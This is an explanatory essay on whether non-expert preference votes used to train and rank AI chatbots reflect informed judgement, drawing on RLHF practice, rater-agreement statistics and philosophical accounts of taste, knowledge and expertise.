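# Do preference ratings by non-experts reflect informed judgement of AI systems?

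## Who rates AI answers and what a vote records

Preference data record which of two or more AI answers people chose, or how they scored the answers. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use these data in training. Operators of public leaderboards use them to rank finished models. Anyone who supplies such a choice or score is a rater (the literature also uses "annotator", "labeler" and "evaluator"). On most questions, most raters are lay raters, who have no special training or experience in the subject. An expert rater has such training or experience. The distinction depends on the task, so a cardiologist is an expert rater of an answer about heart rhythm but a lay rater of one about tax law.

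Developers collect votes because nobody has managed to define a good answer in a form a computer could optimise, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gave this reason for its early work. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) expected human feedback to be most useful where people have complex intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to formalise.

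### One vote from start to finish

Suppose someone visits Chatbot Arena, a public website that researchers opened in 2023, and asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with a blood-pressure tablet. The site selects two models and shows their answers side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation before clicking one of four buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), the models' names appear only after the vote, so the visitor cannot judge by reputation. If the visitor clicks A, the database stores the conversation, the two models' names and an "A".

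Paid raters do something similar. Anthropic's crowdworkers saw two candidate replies at each turn of a conversation, picked the more helpful and honest one, and continued from there, which produced about four comparisons per conversation. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that OpenAI had its contractors rank four to nine answers at once for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36, so a "vote" in a training set may be one of many pairs from one person's ranking.

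### From votes to scores

Votes become useful once a statistician can turn them into numbers, and the standard tool is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each competitor a hidden score. If A has score *a* and B has score *b*, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a−b))

Equal scores give 50%. A gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the gap counts, so adding ten to every score changes nothing. Fitting the formula means searching for the scores under which the recorded votes would have been most probable. (The formula also treats raters as interchangeable, an assumption with consequences of its own.)

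In training, the competitors are individual answers. Developers replace a language model's last layer with one that outputs a single number, then train the resulting reward model to predict which answer raters would choose. The reward model scores both answers in each recorded pair, and the training procedure applies a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that those scores give to the rater's choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the chosen answer scored higher by 1 and 1.31 if the rejected answer did, and the procedure changes the model more when the penalty is larger. After many thousands of pairs, the reward model can score answers that no rater has seen.

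The next step is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The chatbot answers many prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a learning algorithm adjusts the chatbot to produce higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. No human reads the answers at this stage. If a developer had used the visitor's click about ibuprofen this way, it would now be influencing replies about other drugs and perhaps about other subjects. The effect can be large. OpenAI's raters preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those from GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

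A reward model can reproduce raters' choices quite faithfully. Bai and colleagues compared the win rates that their helpfulness model predicted with the rates at which crowdworkers actually chose, and found a very close match. This comparison measures only how well the model predicts choices. The same researchers also wrote two answers to a question about how American presidential elections work. One admitted ignorance and suggested Google. The other explained the Electoral College fluently but gave the total number of electors as 270, which is the number needed to win; the total is 538. The reward models strongly favoured the fluent answer. This evidence is limited because humans wrote both answers and the models had learned only from machine-written ones, but it illustrates how an answer that a model predicts people will prefer can be inaccurate.

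A leaderboard ranks whole models. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) fits one score per model to all the votes and computes a margin of error around each score. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose margins lie entirely above its own, so two models with overlapping margins can share a rank. Earlier versions of the site used Elo ratings, which come from chess. A gap of 1 between two models' fitted scores equals about 174 Elo points. By January 2024, some 90,000 people had cast about 240,000 votes, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports a later total of over 3 million.

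### Who the raters are

Crowdworkers take short jobs on platforms such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, Upwork and Prolific. Anthropic's 2022 dataset came largely from a small number of them. Early on, roughly 20 people produced about 80% of the data, and the company later kept a regular group of around 30. It picked them by the quality of their writing and did not test their judgement directly, because it guessed that people who write well and hold interesting conversations also judge answers well. Anthropic paid Mechanical Turk workers by the task and Upwork workers by the hour, and aimed to pay both well above California's minimum wage. Paying by the task encouraged Mechanical Turk workers to have quicker conversations, and they supplied 80 to 85% of the regular group's comparisons in a typical week.

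Anthropic mostly let its workers decide for themselves what "helpful" meant. It told them that "lying isn't helpful" and, in a longer set of guidelines, asked them to check specific factual claims. The researchers did not expect much checking in practice, and they noticed that workers often preferred answers containing broken web links. Checking a link takes seconds and no expertise, so time and incentive must affect the ratings as well as knowledge.

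Other projects screen raters more strictly. For *HREF* (2024), a test of how well models follow instructions, researchers recruited native English speakers with at least a bachelor's degree, gave 50 of them a ten-item qualifying test, kept 16 and paid them $16 an hour. The passing mark was nine out of ten, but the items were pairs of answers that were easy to tell apart. Such a test catches inattention but would miss a careful reader who does not know the subject. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which had 468 Prolific workers assess chatbot answers, also included attention checks. Its researchers reviewed cases where the workers disagreed with an AI judge and tended to side with the judge. They suggested the workers' limited knowledge or time as possible reasons.

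Trained contractors work on one project for longer and under closer supervision. OpenAI hired about 40 for InstructGPT through Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Candidates had to identify sensitive texts and rank answers much as the researchers did, and write good replies to delicate prompts. Those who passed received detailed written instructions and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. Of the 19 who answered a survey, about half held an undergraduate degree as their highest qualification, 37% held a master's and none held a doctorate. OpenAI did not choose them for knowledge of medicine or law. It generally told them to skip items for which they lacked the expertise, but this depends on contractors recognising what they do not know.

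Domain professionals (doctors, programmers, mathematicians) are the raters most likely to be experts in what they judge. Developers usually reach them through vendors, who agree on long instructions with the buyer and deliver data in weekly batches. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, says that developers pay vendors a dollar or more for a single human preference, and sometimes more than ten dollars per prompt, though these figures are not the raters' wages. He also says that buyers have to book mathematics and coding work weeks ahead. Lambert, who has commissioned human data himself, considers its collection one of the most opaque parts of the process, and says that no open model has been released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to produce it.

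Leaderboard volunteers are unpaid but can use the models for free. They may ask anything and take as long as they like. They have no grading guide. Chiang and colleagues thought a consistent one would be impractical across so many people, so they chose side-by-side comparison. People in their data cast fewer than three votes each on average, so few have the chance to become practised.

Finally, there are product users, who may not think of themselves as raters. ChatGPT sometimes shows users two replies and prompts them to choose the better one, many chatbots have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and image generators learn from which picture a person selects. These users get almost no instructions and are usually busy with something else. Lambert's *Lecture 8* shows a pair of replies he got from ChatGPT that are so similar in content that it is hard to tell what a choice between them would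 mean.

The balance among these groups has changed since 2022, when the best-known published datasets came from crowdworkers and small teams of contractors. In the September 2026 edition of his book, Lambert writes that "professional workforces" now generate the data for the most popular models. He means people who rate answers as a paid job, and they can still be lay raters of most of the answers they see. His remarks about the demand for mathematics and coding work suggest a shift towards raters with more subject knowledge, but he gives no proportions. A judgement from a leading AI model costs less than a cent, and some research pipelines send only the hardest items to people. If that practice spreads, a larger share of human votes will be on the questions lay raters are least equipped to judge.

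### How often raters agree

Researchers usually check the quality of votes by asking whether two people who see the same pair make the same choice. Raw agreement flatters the raters, because two people tossing coins would agree half the time. Kappa corrects for this. It takes the agreement above chance and divides it by the most that could have been achieved above chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

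Kappa measures agreement between raters beyond what chance would produce, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If two raters agree 70% of the time and would agree 50% of the time by chance, kappa is 0.20 / 0.50 = 0.40. If both raters click A nine times in ten, they would agree 82% of the time even if they ignored the answers, so 85% raw agreement gives a kappa of only 0.17.

When raters give scores instead of choosing between answers, researchers often report the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between the items rated. An ICC of 0.8 means that four-fifths of the variation comes from differences between the answers, and the rest comes from differences between raters or from error.

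The two company papers from 2022 reported agreement as raw percentages. At OpenAI, Ouyang and colleagues found that their screened contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and that a second group, whose votes were not used in training, agreed 77.3% of the time. They called these rates quite high and noted that researchers in an earlier OpenAI project on summaries had agreed with one another 73% of the time. At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues compared their own choices with those of crowdworkers on about 320 examples and found agreement of about 63%, which they called poor. If chance agreement is 50%, these figures correspond to kappas of roughly 0.45 and 0.55 for the two OpenAI groups and 0.26 for Anthropic. The conversion is crude, particularly for OpenAI, because its contractors could declare ties.

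So the raters were responding to something in the answers, but they disagreed on about a quarter or more of the pairs. I would not read the gap between the companies as a difference in competence, and neither figure measures knowledge.

OpenAI's second group of raters skipped the screening test that the first group had passed, yet its members agreed with one another more often. Anthropic's raters wrote their own prompts, and when workers reviewed one another's conversations, those who raised difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores. Agreement scores can therefore penalise raters who take on hard questions. They can also reward shared error, as when two raters both trust a confident tone and agree on a wrong answer.

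### What the record leaves out

A vote carries very little information. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often not correct, only better than the others on offer, and both answers about ibuprofen could be wrong. Developers also leave much of what raters express out of training. Anthropic's workers marked how strongly they preferred an answer, but the company dropped the weakest preferences and treated the rest as equal. OpenAI's contractors flagged invented facts and harmful advice as well as ranking the answers, but the reward model learned from the rankings alone. To save money, OpenAI had only one person judge most comparisons, so the data can't show whether raters would have disagreed about those pairs.

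A vote also does not record the rater's reasons or what the rater knew. Chatbot Arena records little about who the voter is. Its operators can use internet addresses to look for suspicious voting patterns, but an address does not show a voter's profession. If a pharmacist picks answer A because B overlooks a drug interaction, and someone else picks A because it has a friendlier tone and neat bullet points, the two votes are identical in the data and affect the reward model or the ranking equally.

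Instructions to raters do not settle whether a vote records an assessment of an answer or a liking for it. OpenAI told its contractors to put helpfulness above truthfulness while collecting training data, then reversed the order for the final evaluations, so the same vote stood for different standards at different times. Even the final instructions, which define "truthful" and "harmless" at some length, require contractors to decide borderline cases by choosing the answer they would rather receive from an assistant. Applying the definitions calls for assessment, but that choice is much closer to taste.

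## When an opinion counts as an informed judgement

Someone who says "this answer is more accurate" can be wrong, while "I like this answer better" is hard to contradict. Hume, in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), described this as the difference between judgement and sentiment. A judgement refers to a matter of fact, so only one of a thousand different opinions can be true, whereas a thousand people can feel differently about the same object and all be right, because a sentiment refers to nothing beyond itself. Hume was reporting the view of philosophers who thought no standard of taste was possible. He accepted only part of it, because he believed that some people's likings deserve more weight than others'.

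A vote between two AI answers can express a sentiment, a judgement or a mixture. It counts as an informed judgement if the voter bases it on relevant grounds, is able to assess those grounds, and would vote the same way after learning more. Philosophers have long argued about these requirements, mostly with jurors, critics and doctors in mind, and many of their disagreements also apply to raters.

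### Being right without knowing

In Plato's *Theaetetus* (1921 translation), Socrates uses an example from the Athenian courts to argue that true opinion and knowledge are different. Orators speak to a jury, for a time limited by a water-clock, about a robbery or an assault that the jurors did not see. If the orators persuade them of what really happened, the jurors hold a true opinion and reach the correct verdict, but they do not know what happened, because only someone who saw it could know. They have true opinion without knowledge, which would be impossible if the two were the same.

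Nawar, who defends the passage, notes that even scholars who discuss it in detail often find it grossly inconsistent. Socrates first mentions the shortness of the speeches, which suggests that a longer trial might have taught the jurors the truth. He then says that only seeing the crime would give knowledge, in which case no trial could be long enough. For raters, both obstacles are real and need different remedies. An extra minute would help a rater who has no time to click on a web link, but even an afternoon might not help one who cannot follow a clinical trial.

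Plato's *Theaetetus* examines three definitions of knowledge and rejects them all (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Plato on Knowledge in the Theaetetus*). It does not say what would turn true opinion into knowledge, but Plato's *Meno* (1924 translation) suggests an answer. Socrates imagines a guide who has never been to Larisa but has a right opinion about the road, and who gets travellers there just as well as one who knows the way. Socrates then compares true opinions to the statues of Daedalus, which in legend would run off unless tied down. True opinions also tend to leave, he says, until a person fastens them by working out why they are true.

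Plato's *Meno* gives some support to counting uninformed votes. Socrates concedes there that right opinion is no less useful than knowledge for action, since a guide who has never travelled the road to Larisa can still lead people there if his opinion about the way is right. Similarly, if a rater picks the safer of two medical answers for a bad reason, the vote is still correct. That is enough if only the verdict on that pair matters, but developers also use votes on some answers to score others. A rater who chose the right answer because it sounded confident will choose a wrong one when the wrong one sounds more confident, and a reward model trained on such votes can learn to favor confident answers as well as correct ones.

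Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) distinguishes conviction, which rests on grounds valid for anyone who can reason, from persuasion, which rests only on a person's particular character. A persuaded person mistakes a fact about themselves for a fact about the object. Because persuasion and conviction feel the same from the inside, Kant proposed putting the grounds to other people to see whether they have the same effect. He also held that a verdict is mere persuasion if we can explain it entirely by causes in the person, without mentioning what the object is like. A clear example is a rater who always picks the answer on the left, since the position of the text on the screen explains every vote.

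Kant distinguished three degrees of holding something true. Someone who holds an opinion knows that their grounds are not enough to convince even themselves. Someone who believes is convinced but recognises that their grounds would not settle the matter for everyone. Knowledge requires grounds that are sufficient both for the person and for everyone else. His example of belief is a doctor who must treat a patient in danger without knowing what the illness is. The doctor judges from the symptoms that phthisis (a wasting disease, usually tuberculosis) is most likely and acts on that, while accepting that another doctor might judge better. Kant suggested using a bet to test how firm a belief is, because some people who speak with complete assurance will stake one ducat (a gold coin) but hesitate at ten.

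A click on "A is better" looks the same whether the rater merely has an opinion, believes it or knows it. Anthropic's crowdworkers could mark how strongly they preferred an answer, but they lost nothing if a strong preference was wrong, so the mark was a much weaker check on their confidence than a bet.

Kant's external check can fail when people share a bias, because it relies on his presumption that when people of differing character agree, the most likely explanation is the object they are all looking at. If nearly everyone favours fluent prose, a rater can tell others "it reads so well", find that this sways them too, and mistake persuasion for conviction. Betting does not solve the problem, because it measures how confident people are, and they can be confident for poor reasons.

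### Who is fit to judge

Another approach starts with the person judging. Hume used a story from *Don Quixote* in which two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste wine from a large cask. Both say it is good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong. The kinsmen had what Hume called delicacy, the ability to notice small ingredients in a mixture. He added that their palates would have been better even if nobody had emptied the cask, but the bystanders would have been harder to convince. Someone assessing raters is in the same position as those bystanders when nobody has independently established which answer is correct.

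Hume's "true judge" has five qualities, which are delicacy, practice, experience of comparing good and bad examples, freedom from prejudice, and good sense. He thought such judges were rare, but that their joint verdict, where they can be found, is the standard of taste. He also wanted critics to go over any important work more than once, because hurried thought on a first reading hides how the parts relate. Some writing, he said, is "florid and superficial" and pleases at first but soon loses its appeal. Few chatbot votes come from people judging under the conditions he recommended, and visitors to Chatbot Arena generally vote too rarely to get much practice.

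Critics have long accused Hume of arguing in a circle. He defines good art as what true judges approve of, but we seem to need to know which art is good before we can recognise a true judge. Hume raised a similar worry himself when he asked how to distinguish such critics from pretenders, and he admitted that the question was embarrassing. He answered that this is a question of fact, so people can use evidence to argue about whether someone is prejudiced or has good sense. This works for those two qualities, which people also show outside the arts. It also works for delicacy when something can confirm what the critic detected, as emptying the cask did in Hume's story of the wine tasters. It works less well for comparison, because Hume wanted critics who were familiar with the highest excellence of each kind, and somebody must already have identified that excellence. For art he could appeal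 to works such as Homer's, which people have admired for two thousand years, but chatbot answers have no such record.

Mill's *Utilitarianism* (1861) comes closest to the format of an AI leaderboard. Mill asked which of two pleasures is better, leaving aside how much of each there is. His answer was the one that all or almost all people who have experienced both decidedly prefer, apart from any feeling that they ought to prefer it. If these people disagree, the majority decides. Mill would therefore settle the matter by pairwise votes, but only people who have experienced both pleasures could vote. He argued that there is no other way to decide, since even to find out which of two pains is sharper, we have to ask people who have felt both.

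Having read two answers qualifies a rater to say which was more pleasant to read, but not which is safer to follow, because very few raters have tried following both. Mill himself limited his test of pleasures to how agreeable they are, apart from their consequences, but with medical advice the consequences are the main concern.

An obvious objection to Mill is that many people who know both the higher and the lower pleasures choose the lower ones. Mill replied that some of them give in to temptation while knowing better, and that others have lost the capacity for higher pleasures through lack of use. Both happen, but if he can say this about anyone who calmly prefers the lower pleasure, no one's preference could count against his view. He needs evidence of lost capacity other than the choice itself. A developer would make the same mistake if it dropped raters as incompetent only because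 they disagreed with its experts.

In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, Rawls (1951) defined competent judges by characteristics that generally help people come to know things. He wanted to test moral principles against these judges' verdicts, so his definition could not require them to accept the right principles or give the right verdicts. Competent judges are of at least normal intelligence, know what an average intelligent person knows about the world, and know the particular facts of the case. They look for reasons on both sides, reconsider in the light of new evidence, and try to allow for personal bias. They can also imagine other people's interests vividly enough to give them the same care as their own.

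OpenAI's screening for InstructGPT partly broke Rawls's rule, since candidates had to rank answers much as the researchers did. This is a sensible way to find people who will apply a company's standard, but it makes the contractors' later agreement with the researchers poor evidence that the standard is sound.

Even competent judges sometimes judge badly, so Rawls counted only their considered judgements. The judge must not stand to suffer or gain from the verdict. The case must be real, and the judge must have inquired carefully into the facts, heard all sides and feel certain. The verdict must not come from consciously applying a moral principle, because Rawls meant to use such verdicts to test moral principles. Competent judges must also give the same verdict on similar cases at other times and places. If a third of them decide one way, a third decide the other way and a third cannot say,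 none of their verdicts is a considered judgement.

Some of Rawls's criteria favour lay raters. He required no special training or unusual intelligence, and he objected to ideologies that reserve competence for a race or class, because belonging to one has no known connection with coming to know anything. He also said that a considered judgement gives no reasons and "simply states the felt preference", so the lack of an explanation doesn't disqualify a rating. But most raters fail his requirement of careful inquiry into the facts. Rawls could require little knowledge because he had in mind ordinary conflicts of interest, which most adults have had occasion to think about. When raters judge answers about drugs, the facts they need to know include how the drugs act.

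The philosophers R.M. Hare and Peter Singer accused Rawls of subjectivism because, in their view, his method reduces moral truth to whatever certain people happen to think. O'Neil replied in *On Rawls' Justification Procedure* that Rawls relies on judgements that competent judges share, that objectivity requires only a rational procedure for justifying principles, and that everyone has to appeal to consensus at some point. How much this dispute matters for ratings depends on the subject. Competent judges could all be wrong about a drug interaction, and someone could discover their mistake. It is less clear what anyone could discover about the tact of a condolence letter beyond what careful and sympathetic readers agree on.

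### What people would want if they knew more

Whether a preference counts as informed can also depend on how it would change if the person learned more. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, gives some everyday examples. A thirsty man wants the liquid in a glass until he learns that it is poison. Another wants to see a man hanged until he learns that the man is the defence attorney, not the accused. In each case, the new information seems to have improved the desire.

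Several philosophers and economists turned this observation into a theory. Norlin (1995) summarises the idea in a review: roughly, a person's good is whatever she would choose for her own life if her intellect and imagination gave her a complete grasp of her circumstances and of the lives open to her. The versions differ in detail:

- Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), called a desire rational if it would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts. He named this process cognitive psychotherapy.
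- The economist John Harsanyi separated people's manifest preferences, which show in what they choose, from their true preferences. True preferences are those they would have with all the relevant facts, the most careful reasoning and a calm state of mind.
- Peter Railton, writing in 1986, added an adviser. A person's good is what a fully informed version of that person would want the actual, less informed person to want.

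Someone who knew everything about ibuprofen would have no wish to look it up, but looking it up is still useful to the rest of us. Railton's addition accounts for this, because the fully informed version of a person would want the uninformed one to look it up.

David Sobel and Connie Rosati raised the best-known objections to full-information theories. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's point that the limitations these theories remove "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". For example, a reader who already knows how every detective story ends is better informed than other readers but a worse judge of whether one is exciting. Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, argued against the idea that one person could take in, from a single point of view, what it would be like to live each of her possible lives. Those lives would give her different characters and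 concerns, and it is doubtful that one point of view could contain them all.

Rosati also argued that the judgements of a fully informed self lack authority over the actual person. People have ideals about what kind of person to become, and these can conflict with their present motives. She claimed that full-information theories cannot handle such ideals properly because they identify a person with her current motives. Beaulieu (1997) answers in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that the theories can count personal ideals among those motives.

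These objections are strongest against theories about whole lives and complete information. To judge a vote, we only need to know whether a rater who chose one answer about ibuprofen would still choose it after learning a few facts that a pharmacist could explain in a paragraph. The rater's character and values stay the same, so this test relies on neither the bird's-eye standpoint nor the authority of a distant ideal self.

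Sobel's point still has some force, and it favours lay raters. Learning can change tastes as well as correct mistakes. A physicist who has read hundreds of explanations of gravity may find a plain one tedious, even if it is just what a fourteen-year-old needs. More information can therefore make someone a worse judge of whether an explanation is clear to a beginner.

### Choosing between two confident answers

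Most of these accounts describe an ideal judge or an ideal state of information. Goldman (2001), in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, starts instead with a novice facing two apparent experts who contradict each other. The novice has no opinions on the subject, or none he trusts enough to settle the dispute, and cannot become an expert before deciding. Goldman asks whether such a novice can ever be justified in trusting one expert over the other. He traces the problem to Plato's *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether a layman can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one.

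Suppose the visitor to Chatbot Arena who asked about taking ibuprofen with a blood-pressure tablet gets two confident replies. According to answer A, the combination is fine because the drugs do different jobs, and the visitor should take the ibuprofen with food. According to answer B, ibuprofen can weaken the effect of many blood-pressure drugs and strain the kidneys, and the visitor should ask a pharmacist first. B is closer to standard medical advice. Could the visitor be justified in choosing it?

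Goldman called experts' statements esoteric if they belong to the experts' field and a novice cannot check them from personal knowledge, and exoteric if they lie outside the field and a novice may be able to check them. Some esoteric statements use technical terms that the novice does not understand. Others, such as "ibuprofen can strain the kidneys", are understandable, but the novice still cannot assess them. Readers of a clear answer can therefore feel able to judge it when they have only understood it. Lay raters can still see whether an answer addresses the question, contradicts itself, gets simple arithmetic wrong or ignores another tablet they mentioned, and on these points a careful lay rater may do as well as a doctor.

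For the esoteric part, Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that a novice might use.

**Arguments.** A novice who cannot follow the substance of a debate may still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered. Goldman regarded this as a sign, though not a conclusive one, that the first expert knows more. Quick and smooth replies are a much weaker sign, because practised debaters and coached witnesses can produce them without knowing more. Two chatbot answers shown side by side do not respond to each other, so the visitor sees little except how polished they are. A persistent visitor could use the follow-up turns to ask A about B's claim about kidneys.

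**Agreement from other experts.** The visitor could look the question up elsewhere. Goldman warned against simply counting supporters, since a guru's followers repeat whatever the guru believes, and a rumour is no more credible when a fourth person repeats it from the same source. Asking more chatbots carries a similar risk, because their developers train them on much of the same text. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that siding with the majority is often a bad idea but argues that Goldman's case against it depends on a principle about non-independent opinions that does not always hold.

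**Credentials and appraisals.** Degrees and professional licences record the judgement of other experts. The nearest equivalent for a chatbot is the model's name, which Chatbot Arena hides until after the vote. Hiding the names serves one of Hume's requirements, freedom from prejudice, but withholds information that Goldman would let a novice use.

A novice can consider experts' interests and biases, and distrust an expert who gains from one side of the dispute. A visitor rating two anonymous models has no such information to compare.

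Novices can eventually find out whether some statements were true. A regular user could therefore learn over many months which model's advice tends to be right. But a visitor who doesn't know which model wrote which answer cannot use such a track record before voting.

The visitor could be justified in choosing B, but mostly by doing something the voting page does not require, such as checking a reliable health website. Without that, the choice will probably depend on style and on features a non-expert can recognize.

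*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) is more pessimistic. It argues that Goldman's kinds of evidence are helpful in a general way, but that using them well enough to settle a dispute takes real expertise. A novice has to know which credentials are relevant and which objections are serious, and that partly depends on knowledge of the field. The paper recommends giving up on the problem and working to improve the conditions for trust. This seems right about disputes between specialists at the edge of knowledge. It applies less well to the ibuprofen question, where standard advice exists and is easy to find.

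Goldman defined an expert as someone who has many true beliefs about a field, more than the great majority of people have, and the skill to apply them to new questions. He distinguished expertise from a reputation for it. When a developer hires "medical experts" as raters, it selects them by degree or job title, which usually goes with expertise but does not guarantee it for a particular question.

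### Four tests

The following four tests are a synthesis of these accounts. No philosopher named above proposed them as a set.

**The rater holds a settled view.** The rater would make the same choice if shown the same pair tomorrow. This test draws on Rawls's requirement that judgements be certain and stable, and on Plato's image of opinions that run away. Some raters click an answer without having a view, and survey researchers call such a reply a non-attitude.

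**An informed opinion rests on features relevant to the question.** If the question is whether a drug combination is safe, a response's claim about kidneys is relevant, but its tidy bullet points are not. This is a practical form of Kant's distinction between conviction and persuasion.

**The rater can tell good from bad on those features.** A rater who pays attention to the claim about kidneys but would find a false claim equally convincing does not meet this condition. Hume's delicacy and Goldman's point about esoteric statements both concern this ability. The rater can judge by intuition, if they acquired it under conditions that make intuition reliable, or by looking things up.

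An informed judgement would survive more information, provided the information is true and relevant. This proviso is needed because a convincing falsehood could lead anyone to abandon a sound judgement. The condition is a weaker version of the one in full-information theories.

A sincere preference can pass the first test and fail all the others. The visitor might sincerely prefer A because it is warm and reassuring, and choose it again next week. But warmth has no bearing on whether the drugs are safe together, the visitor could not have told a true statement about kidneys from a false one, and they would change their choice after a minute with a pharmacist. Their vote accurately records their preference but is very weak evidence about which answer is safer.

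The following cases show other ways an opinion can pass some of the tests but fail others. Each concerns which answer about ibuprofen is safer to follow.

| Rater and choice | Settled view | Relevant grounds | Able to assess them | Survives information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visitor picks A for its warm tone | Yes | No | No | No |
| Visitor picks B for its neat layout | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Pharmacist in a hurry picks A because it is shorter | Yes | No | Yes | No |
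| Visitor checks a health website and picks B | Yes | Yes | Yes, with help | Yes |
| Pharmacist reads both and picks B | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The visitor who likes B's layout is right by luck, like Plato's jury, which reached a true verdict without knowledge. More information would only confirm the visitor's choice, so the fourth test alone would count a lucky guess as an informed judgement. The hurried pharmacist shows that expertise doesn't help a rater who does not use it. The visitor who checks a website is a lay rater, but a few minutes' effort makes that visitor's judgement an informed one.

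Other questions require much less of the rater. Someone who asks for a short poem for a friend's birthday card needs no training in verse to pick the funnier of two. Despite his demanding standard, Hume thought some differences of taste are blameless. In one of his examples, which fits chatbot answers well, one person's ear is "entirely turned towards conciseness" and another person delights in rich and copious expression. He saw no standard by which to decide between them. When the question is purely what somebody likes, a settled view may be all a vote requires, because the rater is the authority on the answer.

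Many votes mix taste with judgements of fact. A visitor may prefer one medical answer because it is brief and because they believe it is correct. The voting buttons don't record these reasons separately, so a single vote can express both the visitor's taste, on which they are the authority, and an uninformed judgement about the medicine.

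## Whether raters need to be informed: three roles they can play

Whether uninformed ratings are a problem depends on what the developer wants them for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that raters can play. In the first, extension, raters stand in for a chatbot's designers, who cannot read every answer, and try to judge as the designers would. In the second, evidence, raters tell the designers something they do not know. This may be a fact, such as whether a substance is toxic at a given dose, or a community's opinion, such as whether people find an expression offensive. In the third, authority, raters represent the public and settle a question much as a legislature does, without claiming to have found the correct answer.

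The roles come apart when designers disagree with their raters. They can simply overrule stand-ins, who were only trying to guess what the designers thought. If well-placed witnesses contradict them, they have a reason to change their minds. If a representative body outvotes them, they can keep their opinion but have a reason to comply anyway. Coyne works out what each role means for running a rating project:

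| Role | Whom to choose | A suitable question | How to check the raters | What to feed the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to decide as the designers would | "Which best fits company policy?" | Against the designers' own answers, or by agreement between raters | Usually the majority verdict |
| Evidence about a fact | People who know the subject | "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?" | Agreement between raters | Often the majority verdict |
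| Evidence about a community | A representative sample, or people who know the community's views well | "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" | Neither check is suitable | The percentage who said yes |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" | Neither check is suitable | Whatever a fair voting rule produces |

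Raters need to know the subject only when their ratings serve as evidence about facts. Raters who stand in for the designers need to know the company's policy, and those who report on a community need to know the community, but neither group needs to know pharmacology to rate drug advice. A member of a representative sample needs little more than a settled view, which is one of the four tests in the previous section. Coyne points out an exception. If the designers' policy on drug advice is simply that it should be correct, the raters who stand in for them have to be able to tell whether it is.

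### Sixty votes out of a hundred

Suppose a developer shows 100 people answer A, which says that ibuprofen is fine with a blood-pressure tablet if taken with food. The developer asks them, "Is this answer harmful?" and 60 say yes. Two people picked at random from this group would agree 51.5% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected if each had tossed a coin.

If the raters are stand-ins, this is a bad result. If company policy requires answers about drug combinations to send the user to a pharmacist, Answer A breaks that policy, so the right verdict is yes and 40 people got it wrong. The designers should rewrite the instructions or retrain the raters. They can also judge the answer themselves, but then they learn nothing more about it from the 60 votes.

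Now suppose the developer wants to know whether following the answer is likely to injure someone. Either the 60 who said yes or the 40 who said no are wrong. If all 100 had voted by tossing a coin, 60 or more would say yes only about 3% of the time, so something probably influenced the votes, but it could have been a general distrust of pills. A pharmacist's verdict would be better evidence than all 100 votes. Coyne thinks recording the majority verdict on a factual question can be defensible, by reasoning like that of Condorcet's jury theorem, but this depends on the voters having some ability to tell which answer is right.

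Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, object to treating disagreement as noise even when the question has a correct answer. They note that specialists who label clinical data can disagree significantly and for informative reasons. Disagreement among raters should also make a developer less confident in any system trained on their ratings. Agreement is therefore a limited check on factual ratings. Low agreement shows that somebody is mistaken, but the minority a developer discards may be the only raters who noticed a danger.

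When ratings are used as evidence about a community, the same split is useful information rather than a fault. If the 100 raters are a random sample of the public, the developer has learned that about 60% of people consider the answer harmful, give or take ten percentage points. Recording only "harmful" would discard most of this information. The raters don't need to know anything about kidneys, because the question is what people think. For the same reason, the result would be of little use to someone deciding whether to take the tablets.

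If raters have authority, the 60 win under majority rule, and the developer has a reason to train its chatbot not to give such answers, even if its own doctors consider them harmless. Being outvoted does not mean the 40 made a mistake. If everyone had agreed beforehand to require a two-thirds majority, the same votes would not change the chatbot's answers. Coyne regards majority rule as the usual default but says that choosing a rule takes further moral argument.

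Raters cannot tell from the question "Is this answer harmful?" which of these roles they are playing, and the role can affect their judgement. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Balagopalan and colleagues in which people judged, for example, whether an outfit matched a description or whether it broke a dress code based on that description. People were less likely to report a violation than to report the features that amounted to one, apparently because they took into account that a violation could get someone punished. A developer might therefore count a different number of harmful answers depending on whether it asks raters if an answer contains dangerous advice or if the answer should be banned.

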